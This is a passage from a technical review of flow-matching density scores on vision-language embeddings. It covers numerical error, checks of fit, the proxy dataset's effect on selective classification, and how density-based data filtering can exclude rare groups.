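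Some evidence suggests that the networks do not simply memorise the proxy data. The part of GeoFlowVLM that learns the separate image and text densities has 42 million parameters, while the 990,000 image embeddings alone contain about a billion numbers. Nautiyal and colleagues also saved the network every 50,000 steps and tested each version on held-out pairs. In every run, the last version, saved after 600,000 steps, gave the best likelihood. If the network had begun to memorise, the likelihood of held-out pairs should have started to fall.

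Fine detail in the density estimate may matter little for selective classification. When Ju and colleagues increased the proxy dataset from 50,000 to one million pairs, Acc@90 on ImageNet rose only from 73.3% to 73.8%. Twenty times as much data should reveal much finer structure, so the ranking of ImageNet photographs probably depends mostly on the broad layout of the embeddings.

### Paths through untrained regions

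The computer scores an image by running the flow backwards from the image's embedding at time 1. For an unfamiliar image, this path starts in a region where the network has had no training.

In hundreds of dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to any embedding, so a training point at time t lies about (1 − t) × 90° from its target embedding. The angle is 45° at time 0.5 and 18° at time 0.8. At time 1, the training points are the proxy embeddings themselves.

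Suppose the embedding of an unfamiliar image is 50° from the nearest proxy embedding. Training points lie that far from their targets only at about time 0.44. REPVLM evaluates the network at times 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Unless the backward path moves closer to the proxy embeddings, the first three evaluations use positions unlike any the network was trained on at those times.

The network still returns a velocity and a divergence there, but it is extrapolating. The resulting score may happen to be high, as it should be, but the training loss does not require it. Errors near time 1 can also have a large effect on the total, because the field changes fastest then. Nautiyal and colleagues note that the slopes of the target velocity grow in proportion to 1/(1 − t).

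A flow moves probability without creating any, so the total stays at 1, and the network still cannot give a high density to all unfamiliar inputs. But a very small region can have a high density and still contain almost no probability, like the needle in Kamkari and colleagues' example. Training would barely penalise the network for wrongly giving such a region a high density.

### Too few steps

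The divergence changes continuously, but the computer evaluates it at only a few points in time to approximate the integral. Ju and colleagues use five steps of Euler's method, which treats the divergence as constant during each step. Nautiyal and colleagues use ten Euler steps when they test REPVLM. For GeoFlowVLM, they use ten steps of the midpoint method, which evaluates the field halfway through each step, and they make the steps shorter near the data. The last step covers 0.01 units of time, whereas an Euler step covers 0.1 or 0.2.

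The one-dimensional example that introduced the score shows how much this matters. In that example, a flow squeezed standard normal noise to a standard deviation of 0.1, and the exact divergence integral was −2.303. The table gives the results of the three methods on the same flow, and the last column shows the total error if 1,023 dimensions all behaved this way.

| Method | Divergence integral | Error over 1,023 dimensions |
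|---|---|---|
| 5 Euler steps | −1.688 | 629 nats |
| 10 Euler steps | −2.105 | 203 nats |
| 10 midpoint steps, shorter near the data | −2.307 | 5 nats |

Real embeddings are not as simple as those in the example, so its figures only indicate how large the error could be. In the example, ten Euler steps alone make the fit look worse by 0.2 nats per dimension. GeoFlowVLM's lead over REPVLM on held-out web images was 0.52 nats per dimension with CLIP, or about 530 nats per image. Some of that lead may therefore come from how the scores were calculated and not from the densities themselves.

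Errors in the density estimate can change the order of the scores only if they differ between inputs. Ten Euler steps underestimate the log-density by 0.20 nats when the data have a standard deviation of 0.1, but by only 0.12 nats when it is 0.2. The density is therefore underestimated more in dense regions than in sparse ones, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

Five steps seem to be enough for ranking ImageNet photographs, since Acc@90 was no better with eight. Acc@90 also varied less between runs with five steps, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, compared with 0.9 for one step and 1.3 for two.

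### Noise from the probes

Random probes add another error, which differs from image to image. A short calculation gives its minimum size. Suppose the flow squeezes all n directions at the same rate c, so the divergence is −cn. The estimate from a probe ε is then −c‖ε‖². If the probe's entries are standard normal, ‖ε‖² averages n and has a standard deviation of √(2n). A single estimate therefore has a relative error of √(2/n), and unequal squeezing makes the error larger. With one new probe at each of K steps, the standard deviation of the total is at least

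√(2/(nK)) × |divergence integral|

For CLIP embeddings of 1,024 numbers, REPVLM's average score is −3.49 nats per dimension, compared with −2.05 for the uniform density. Multiplying the difference of 1.44 by 1,023 dimensions gives a divergence integral of about −1,470 nats. With five steps and one probe per step, the noise in each score is at least 29 nats. This is a rough calculation, not a measurement from either paper. Nautiyal and colleagues tested REPVLM with ten steps and five probes per step, which lowers the minimum to about 9 nats.

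Some differences between real image collections are no larger than this. In those tests, bird photographs scored on average 31 nats higher than held-out web images, and everyday scenes from Flickr30k scored 143 nats higher. If two images truly differ by 31 nats and each score has 29 nats of noise, the scores rank them in the wrong order about 23% of the time. For a difference of 143 nats, the order is wrong about once in 4,000 comparisons. Averages over a collection are much more reliable, since the noise changes the mean of 5,000 scores by only about 0.4 nats.

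GeoFlowVLM's probes, whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, remove most of this minimum. Before projection onto the tangent space, the squared length of such a probe is always exactly n, so equal squeezing in all directions produces almost no noise, and almost all the noise comes from differences between directions.

Nautiyal and colleagues also tried a faster setting for GeoFlowVLM, with half as many network evaluations and one probe instead of four. In one training run, Acc@90 on ImageNet was 83.7% with the fast setting and 83.6% with the usual one. Scoring an image took 0.17 milliseconds instead of 0.69. Small errors seem to do little harm when a user only needs to separate the lowest-scoring tenth of a collection from the rest. They matter more when a threshold falls among many images with similar scores.

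### When a poor density reverses the ranking

The clearest failure in the experiments of Ju and colleagues came from the Gaussian mixture. On ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy fell almost every time they rejected more of the high-scoring drawings, giving a Spearman correlation of −0.993. The correlation was also negative with the other two proxy datasets (−0.760 and −1.000), while REPVLM's was 1.000 with all three. Both methods used the same encoder and the same drawings, so the encoder alone cannot explain the opposite results.

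Ju and colleagues do not trace the cause of the reversal, but a normal distribution with the wrong shape can easily reverse a ranking. In an earlier example, half the data lay tightly around −1 and half around +1, with almost nothing near 0. The exact NLL was 48.62 at 0 and −0.69 at 1. A single normal distribution fitted to the same data peaks at 0, where its NLL is 0.92, compared with 1.42 at 1. The emptiest point between the groups is therefore scored as the most familiar. A mixture can produce the same error wherever one of its normal distributions covers several groups of data.

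The mixture's correlation also varied a lot. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.799 with Conceptual Captions, −0.595 with DataComp and 0.881 with LAION. On ImageNet with Conceptual Captions, it averaged 0.355 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.465.

A simple density can work well with one encoder and fail with another. Whitened CLIP, which uses one normal distribution, reached a correlation of 1.000 on ImageNet-Sketch with the small CLIP encoder but −0.964 with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder.

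A better fit does not guarantee a better detector, as GeoFlowVLM's out-of-distribution results with CLIP showed. No training example directly constrains the density at unfamiliar images. With SigLIP, neither GeoFlowVLM nor REPVLM was consistently ahead. The two methods also differed in training, where GeoFlowVLM drew 24 times as many image-text pairs as REPVLM but divided them among four densities (images, texts, images given their text, and texts given their image) instead of two.

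### Flow matching and an older kind of flow

In *MATCH*, Kruse, Schween and Rosenhahn (2026) compare flow matching with RealNVP, an older normalizing flow made of simple reversible layers. They first trained both on points that form two interlocking half-moons, placed in spaces of increasing dimension. Flow matching continued to reproduce the moons as the number of dimensions grew, whereas RealNVP soon began to fail. This is relevant to embeddings because they too may vary in far fewer directions than they have dimensions.

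They then looked for defects in photographs of industrial objects. MATCH learns a flow for features that a frozen image classifier produces from photographs of intact objects. Its closest competitor, Multi-Flow, uses a flow based on RealNVP. The test dataset, Real-IAD, shows 30 kinds of object from five angles. The last row of the table shows how well each method outlines the damaged area, where 1 is the best possible score.

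| Task | MATCH | Multi-Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defective photographs (AUROC) | 0.912 | 0.903 |
| Finding defective objects (AUROC) | 0.956 | 0.959 |
| Outlining the damage | 0.948 | 0.879 |

MATCH is much better at outlining damage but about the same at detecting it. The methods also differ in network design, so flow matching may not explain the whole improvement. MATCH borrows much of its design from Reverse Distillation, which does not model a density and scored 0.927 at outlining damage. When Kruse and colleagues gave Reverse Distillation as many parameters as MATCH, it reached an AUROC of only 0.868 at detecting defective photographs, so network size does not explain MATCH's lead on that task.

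The comparison also does not test the full density, because MATCH, like logpZO, leaves out the divergence. MATCH can still compute a score because its noise is normally distributed. When Kruse and colleagues added the divergence, the AUROC stayed at 0.912 with one, two or four probes, and the speed fell from 18.8 frames per second to 5.4 or less. With one probe, the divergence was 0.57% as large as the rest of the score.

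Kruse and colleagues suggest that the learned field is so smooth that it has almost no local divergence. That would be surprising for an accurate density. If the features of intact objects lie near a low-dimensional surface, a flow has to squeeze the noise strongly to produce them, which requires a large negative divergence. The tiny value may therefore mean that the network has not learned the density accurately, even though its score finds defects well. A small divergence here is no reason to drop the term from REPVLM, where it accounts for every difference between scores.

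### Checking the fit on held-out data

A basic check compares the average NLL of held-out embeddings with the uniform baseline. This detects a network that has learned nothing or has only memorised its training data. REPVLM and GeoFlowVLM both pass. Their average NLLs for CLIP text embeddings are −3.63 and −4.09 nats per dimension, respectively, far below the uniform baseline of −2.05, and their image densities do similarly well.

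This check can miss serious errors away from familiar images. A model could move 1% of its probability to inputs that never occur and lose only 0.01 nats per familiar image, where the total is about −4,100. That total also includes any error from the solver. Repeating the calculation with more steps would show the size of that error. A fair comparison of two models requires the same solver for both.

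### Checking that two densities agree

GeoFlowVLM permits a stricter test because it learns how images and texts occur together. Knowing the caption should raise the density of the matching image, and knowing the image should raise the density of its caption. For the true densities, the two ratios are equal:

p(image | text) / p(image) = p(text | image) / p(text)

Suppose 1% of images show tigers, 1% of captions mention tigers, and 0.8% of pairs do both. A tiger caption raises the probability of a tiger image from 1% to 80%, and a tiger image raises the probability of a tiger caption by the same factor of 80. The logarithm of this factor, averaged over real pairs, is the mutual information of images and texts, which is never negative.

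Nautiyal and colleagues estimated it from both sides on 2,000 held-out pairs. They tried four versions of the network, each after 100,000 training steps with CLIP:

| Network | Parameters | Estimate from images | Estimate from texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One branch with 6 blocks | 42 million | −24.1 nats | −487.8 nats |
| One branch with 14 blocks | 84 million | −4.6 nats | 15.3 nats |
| Two branches with 2 blocks each | 42 million | 60.8 nats | 63.0 nats |
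| Two branches with 6 blocks each | 84 million | 34.5 nats | 35.6 nats |

The first version fails badly, estimating that a caption is far less likely given its matching image than without it. Nautiyal and colleagues think that the plain and conditional densities competed for the same parameters. They therefore give the plain densities their own branch and use a second one to learn only the correction needed for the caption or image. The third row shows that this helps even without extra parameters.

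Agreement does not prove the densities are right. Both two-branch versions pass the check, but their estimates of the mutual information are about 62 and 35 nats. They used the same pairs, so at least one estimate must be far off. The check cannot detect an error that affects the plain and conditional densities equally, because the error cancels in the ratio. After the full 600,000 steps, the final version's estimates were 27 and 28 nats.

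The image and text estimates agree less well on other collections. For Flickr30k with CLIP, they were 15 and 7 nats respectively. They need not match exactly there, because the pairs come from a different source than the training data. The test does not apply to REPVLM, because REPVLM learns no conditional densities.

### Checking samples and repeated runs

A flow can also generate embeddings, which a researcher can compare with real ones. Nautiyal and colleagues drew a ball around each of 2,500 held-out real embeddings, reaching to its third-nearest neighbour. Precision is the share of generated embeddings that fall inside at least one ball, and it is low when the flow produces embeddings unlike real ones. Coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one generated embedding, and it is low when the flow misses some kinds of real embedding.

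For CLIP images, precision was 85% even for other real embeddings, compared with 78% for REPVLM's samples and 74% for GeoFlowVLM's. REPVLM thus produced slightly more realistic samples than GeoFlowVLM despite its worse NLL, so neither measure can replace the other. A model that only copied its training embeddings would do very well on precision and coverage but fail the held-out NLL check.

Rare mistakes are also hard to detect from samples. If a model places 1/10,000 of its probability in a very narrow region far from the data, a set of 2,500 samples will probably contain none from that region, although the density there may be very high.

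Retraining the model with different random seeds and scoring the same inputs with more steps and probes show how much of a result is due to chance. The mixture's erratic correlations on ImageNet suggested that chance was affecting its results. But a result can be consistent across runs and still be wrong, as on ImageNet with SigLIP, where REPVLM's correlation was −0.693 with a standard deviation of only 0.006. Comparing the scores of individual unfamiliar images between runs would be more informative than comparing averages, because runs can differ most where there are no training data.

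### Checking with known strangers

The most direct test is to score inputs that the researcher knows are unfamiliar to the model. This tests the density estimate in regions that held-out data miss, but only for the kinds of input included, so a score that flags satellite photographs may still miss cracked machine parts.

A failure on this test also does not show whether the problem is the encoder, the use of density as a sign of ignorance, or a poor density estimate. Comparing the results with those of another score on the same embeddings can narrow down the cause, as a nearest-neighbour score did for DINOv2 on corrupted images.

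We can only distinguish estimation errors from flaws that even an exact density would have if we know the data's true density. Huang and colleagues tested plain flow matching on a one-dimensional mixture of normal distributions and found a clear gap between the learned density and the true one. The same test would work for embeddings. A researcher could draw half a million points from a known distribution on the 1,024-coordinate sphere, train the flow on them, and compare its scores with the exact ones, both for typical points and for points far from all the others.

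## Is a rare input the same as an unknown one?

A density describes only the data used to fit it. For REPVLM and GeoFlowVLM, that is the proxy dataset, not the much larger collection used to train the encoder. Nautiyal and colleagues write that their score measures novelty relative to the data behind the densities. If a hospital fitted a density to its own X-rays, an ordinary X-ray would get a low score even if CLIP had seen almost none in training. Conversely, a subject missing from the proxy dataset would get a high score even if the encoder's training data covered it well.

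### A thousand examples that leave no trace

Suppose an encoder's training data contain two billion image-text pairs, and 1,000 of them show a particular musical instrument. A random sample of one million pairs is 1/2,000 of the whole, so on average it contains 0.5 pictures of the instrument, and the chance that it contains none is 61%. With 500,000 pairs, the sample size used for REPVLM's main results, that chance is 78%.

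An instrument that appeared only once in the training data would almost certainly be missing from the proxy too. The density can't distinguish it from the first instrument, even though the encoder was trained on a thousand examples of the first. Each instrument's score then depends on how much probability the network happens to assign to its region because of similar instruments. A proxy would need 20 million pairs to contain ten pictures of the first instrument on average.

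Even an exact density of all two billion pairs would measure only shares, not counts. The instrument appears in one pair in two million. In a training set of only two million pairs with the same proportions, it would appear once instead of 1,000 times, but its density would be the same. The argument from averaging nearby examples gives a variance proportional to 1/(n · p), so the variance of the estimate would be 1,000 times as large. More training data reduces ignorance by definition, but it doesn't lower the NLL score if the proportions stay the same.

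### REPVLM with three proxy datasets

Ju and colleagues fitted REPVLM to pairs from three web collections and repeated their selective-classification tests with the small CLIP encoder. The table gives Acc@90.

| Test images | Conceptual Captions | DataComp | LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.3% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| Food101 | 90.4% | 89.9% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.3% | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| ObjectNet | 74.6% | 69.9% | 72.8% |
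| ImageNet-R | 88.5% | 86.8% | 87.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 65.6% | 64.6% | 61.8% |

The choice of proxy changes the result by up to 4.7 points, enough to change which method ranks first. On ObjectNet, REPVLM ranks first with Conceptual Captions, but whitened CLIP beats it with DataComp (70.9%), and conformity beats it with LAION (78.4%).

This encoder was trained on LAION-2B, so the LAION proxy is a sample of its training data. Conceptual Captions still did better on five of the six collections, although the difference on ImageNet is within the variation between runs. With the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, also trained on LAION-2B, Conceptual Captions did best on all six. Ju and colleagues advise users to choose a proxy that represents the encoder's training data, and by that standard LAION should have done best with both encoders.

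Ju and colleagues explain that the density "inherits the cleanliness of the proxy", and LAION is noisy. If a sample contains many blurry pictures, blurry pictures get low scores, which mark them as familiar. They are familiar, since the encoder was trained on many of them, but the encoder may still classify them badly. A cleaner proxy gives blurry pictures higher scores, so it rejects them sooner. If this explanation is right, Conceptual Captions helps partly because it does not accurately represent the encoder's training data.

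The size of the proxy matters less than its source, at least on ImageNet, where increasing it from 50,000 to one million pairs raised Acc@90 by only half a point. Ju and colleagues describe a significant improvement at small sizes followed by a plateau, but their figures rise by only 0.1 points between 50,000 and 500,000 pairs. ImageNet can't show whether more of the same data would help with rare subjects, because most of its classes are well represented on the web. The instrument in the example would be missing from most samples of 50,000 or even one million pairs.

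### Rare but known, common but wrong

An encoder can handle an input well without having seen anything quite like it. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested a CLIP model on photographs whose objects had each appeared in the model's training data, but never all together. Given a caption, the model ranked the right photograph among its top ten about as often for these new combinations as for known ones. It did only slightly worse on the new combinations when it had to find the caption for a photograph.

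How often each object had appeared separately predicted success. Wiedemer and colleagues combined these counts with a geometric mean, which a single rare object pulls down sharply. For objects seen 1,000,000 and 100 times, it is 10,000, whereas the ordinary average is about 500,000. Their results show that a combination can be absent from the training data without being unknown to the encoder. Because they did not measure embedding densities, it is unclear from this work whether REPVLM would give the new combinations high scores.

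*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports a closer link between rarity and error. It used synthetic images that each paired two concepts, and measured how much more often the two occurred together in training captions than their separate frequencies would predict. The correlation between this measure and CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 0.99, with an accuracy gap of 18%. The task was harder because the model had to pick the right label, not just rank it in the top ten. Unusual combinations may therefore make mistakes more likely even when the model knows the parts.

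Errors on common inputs are harder to attribute, but more data reduces ignorance, so one can add data and see which errors disappear. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained one SigLIP model on 10 billion different image-text pairs, ten times each, and another on 100 billion pairs, once each. The error on ImageNet fell only from 25.6% to 24.9%. A lack of varied examples therefore seems to explain few of the remaining errors.

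The extra data helped much more on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world. With ten labelled examples per place, the error in guessing where a photograph came from fell from 59.1% to 53.7%. More data also helped with rare languages. Raising Telugu's share of the data from about 0.04% to 1% cut one model's error in finding the right Telugu caption for an image from 76.7% to 67.8%. In these cases, the models had learned the rare inputs less well.

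Ju and colleagues acknowledge that "density conflates rarity with model ignorance". They warn that the score may flag valid pictures of underrepresented groups alongside real outliers. Where safety or fairness matters, they recommend testing each group separately or having people review high-scoring inputs, and they advise against removing such inputs automatically. Reviewing every high-scoring input is rarely practical for web data. Checking the top 1% of two billion pairs at five seconds each would take about 28,000 hours.

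### Cleaning training data by density

Of the uses Ju and colleagues propose, the warning matters most for removing high-scoring pairs from web data before training a new model. They demonstrated this with a plot of the scores and some high-scoring examples, such as heavily blurred pictures and nonsensical captions. They did not report what share of the high-scoring pairs were bad, and they did not train a model on the filtered data.

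The highest-scoring examples reveal little about what a realistic threshold would remove. Suppose that in a dataset of a million pairs, 900 of the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs are junk, but only 9,000 of the next 49,000 are. Removing the top 5% would delete 9,900 junk pairs and 40,100 good ones. Some of the good ones could be especially useful for training, like the low-density digits that Mukhoti and colleagues chose to label.

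Nobody seems to have measured which people a filter based on embedding density removes. The closest evidence is about CLIP filtering, which keeps a pair if the image and caption embeddings are similar enough. A rare image with a good caption can therefore pass while a common image with a bad caption fails.

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited this filter on 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's unfiltered pool. The filter kept 30% of all pairs but 48% of those with English text. It removed captions containing words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" more often than captions with other identity words, and it removed more data from non-Western websites. In a sample of images with one face, images that recognition software labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and 63.9% afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this shrinking of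 already small groups "exclusion amplification".

The pattern has exceptions. When faces were grouped by race using CLIP embeddings, white faces were the largest group but passed less often than Black or Latino faces, and Asian faces passed least often. The software's labels are unreliable, and some of the differences may come from how carefully captions are written on different websites.

Wang and colleagues measured how such filtering affects the trained model. They compared three training sets of five billion pairs each: a random English sample, an English set chosen by a CLIP filter, and a set chosen by their own classifier, which detects mismatched captions. The table gives average error rates after each model had seen 30 billion examples, counting repeats.

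| Training data | Western-centred tasks | Cultural-diversity tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random English pairs | 23.2% | 49.5% |
| CLIP filter | 22.1% | 55.0% |
| Caption classifier | 23.4% | 61.8% |

The CLIP filter slightly improved results on familiar benchmarks such as ImageNet but worsened results on the cultural tasks by more, so a developer who tested only on ImageNet would see only the improvement. Errors rose by 8 to 10 points in guessing where a photograph was taken, but by only 1 to 2 points in recognising household objects and landmarks.

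A density filter could have a stronger effect on rare groups because it favours common kinds of image by design. Repeated filtering would compound the effect. If a group makes up 2% of the images, and each round removes 30% of its images but 5% of the others, its share falls to 1.5% after one round and 0.4% after five. A density fitted to the filtered data would then score the group as even rarer. This could already affect REPVLM, since the LAION and DataComp collections it uses as proxies were both filtered with CLIP.

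*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) describes the same risk for a model that filters its own training data. Such a model tends to keep samples that fit what it has already learned. The method mixes data to counter this, and the paper suggests balancing minority concepts from the start or filtering subgroups at different levels.

Other measures of probability can select training data without discarding rare examples. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) tested one that favours pairs whose text is informative about the image. Training on the selected quarter of the data raised ImageNet accuracy by 5 to 8 points compared with training on all of it, but the average over 38 tasks barely changed. The method did not beat ordinary CLIP filtering.

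### When the rare cases are the ones of interest

In biology, researchers may want to find the inputs that a density filter would discard. In *LeCellModel*, the study of gene activity in single cells, a low JEPA-SCORE marks a rare kind of cell. The study looked at lung cells from healthy people and patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Among CD4 T cells, a type of immune cell, it found a low-scoring group in which 34.7% of the cells came from patients, compared with 5.3% of all CD4 T cells. These cells had a pattern of gene activity that researchers had previously described only in tumours.

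One test used immune cells exposed to a signalling protein. These cells made up 1% to 10% of the training data. JEPA-SCORE separated them well from resting cells in the three settings where the protein has an established effect. Two scores computed from the same encoder's embeddings, nearest-neighbour density and distance from the average, did worse than chance in those settings. The rare cells therefore did not lie in sparse parts of the embedding space, and their NLL scores would probably have been typical of common inputs. This encoder's training pushes all embeddings towards a normal distribution, which may hide differences in how common the inputs are.

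JEPA-SCORE also depends on which cells researchers collected. In a heart dataset, the correlation between a cell type's average score and its abundance was 0.86, and abundance reflects sampling as well as biology. The study therefore compares scores only within a cell type, so that a cell doesn't count as unusual just because its type is scarce in the dataset. *LeCellModel* acknowledges that even then the method can't yet separate the model's uncertainty from genuine rarity, and that any new cell state it finds must be confirmed experimentally.
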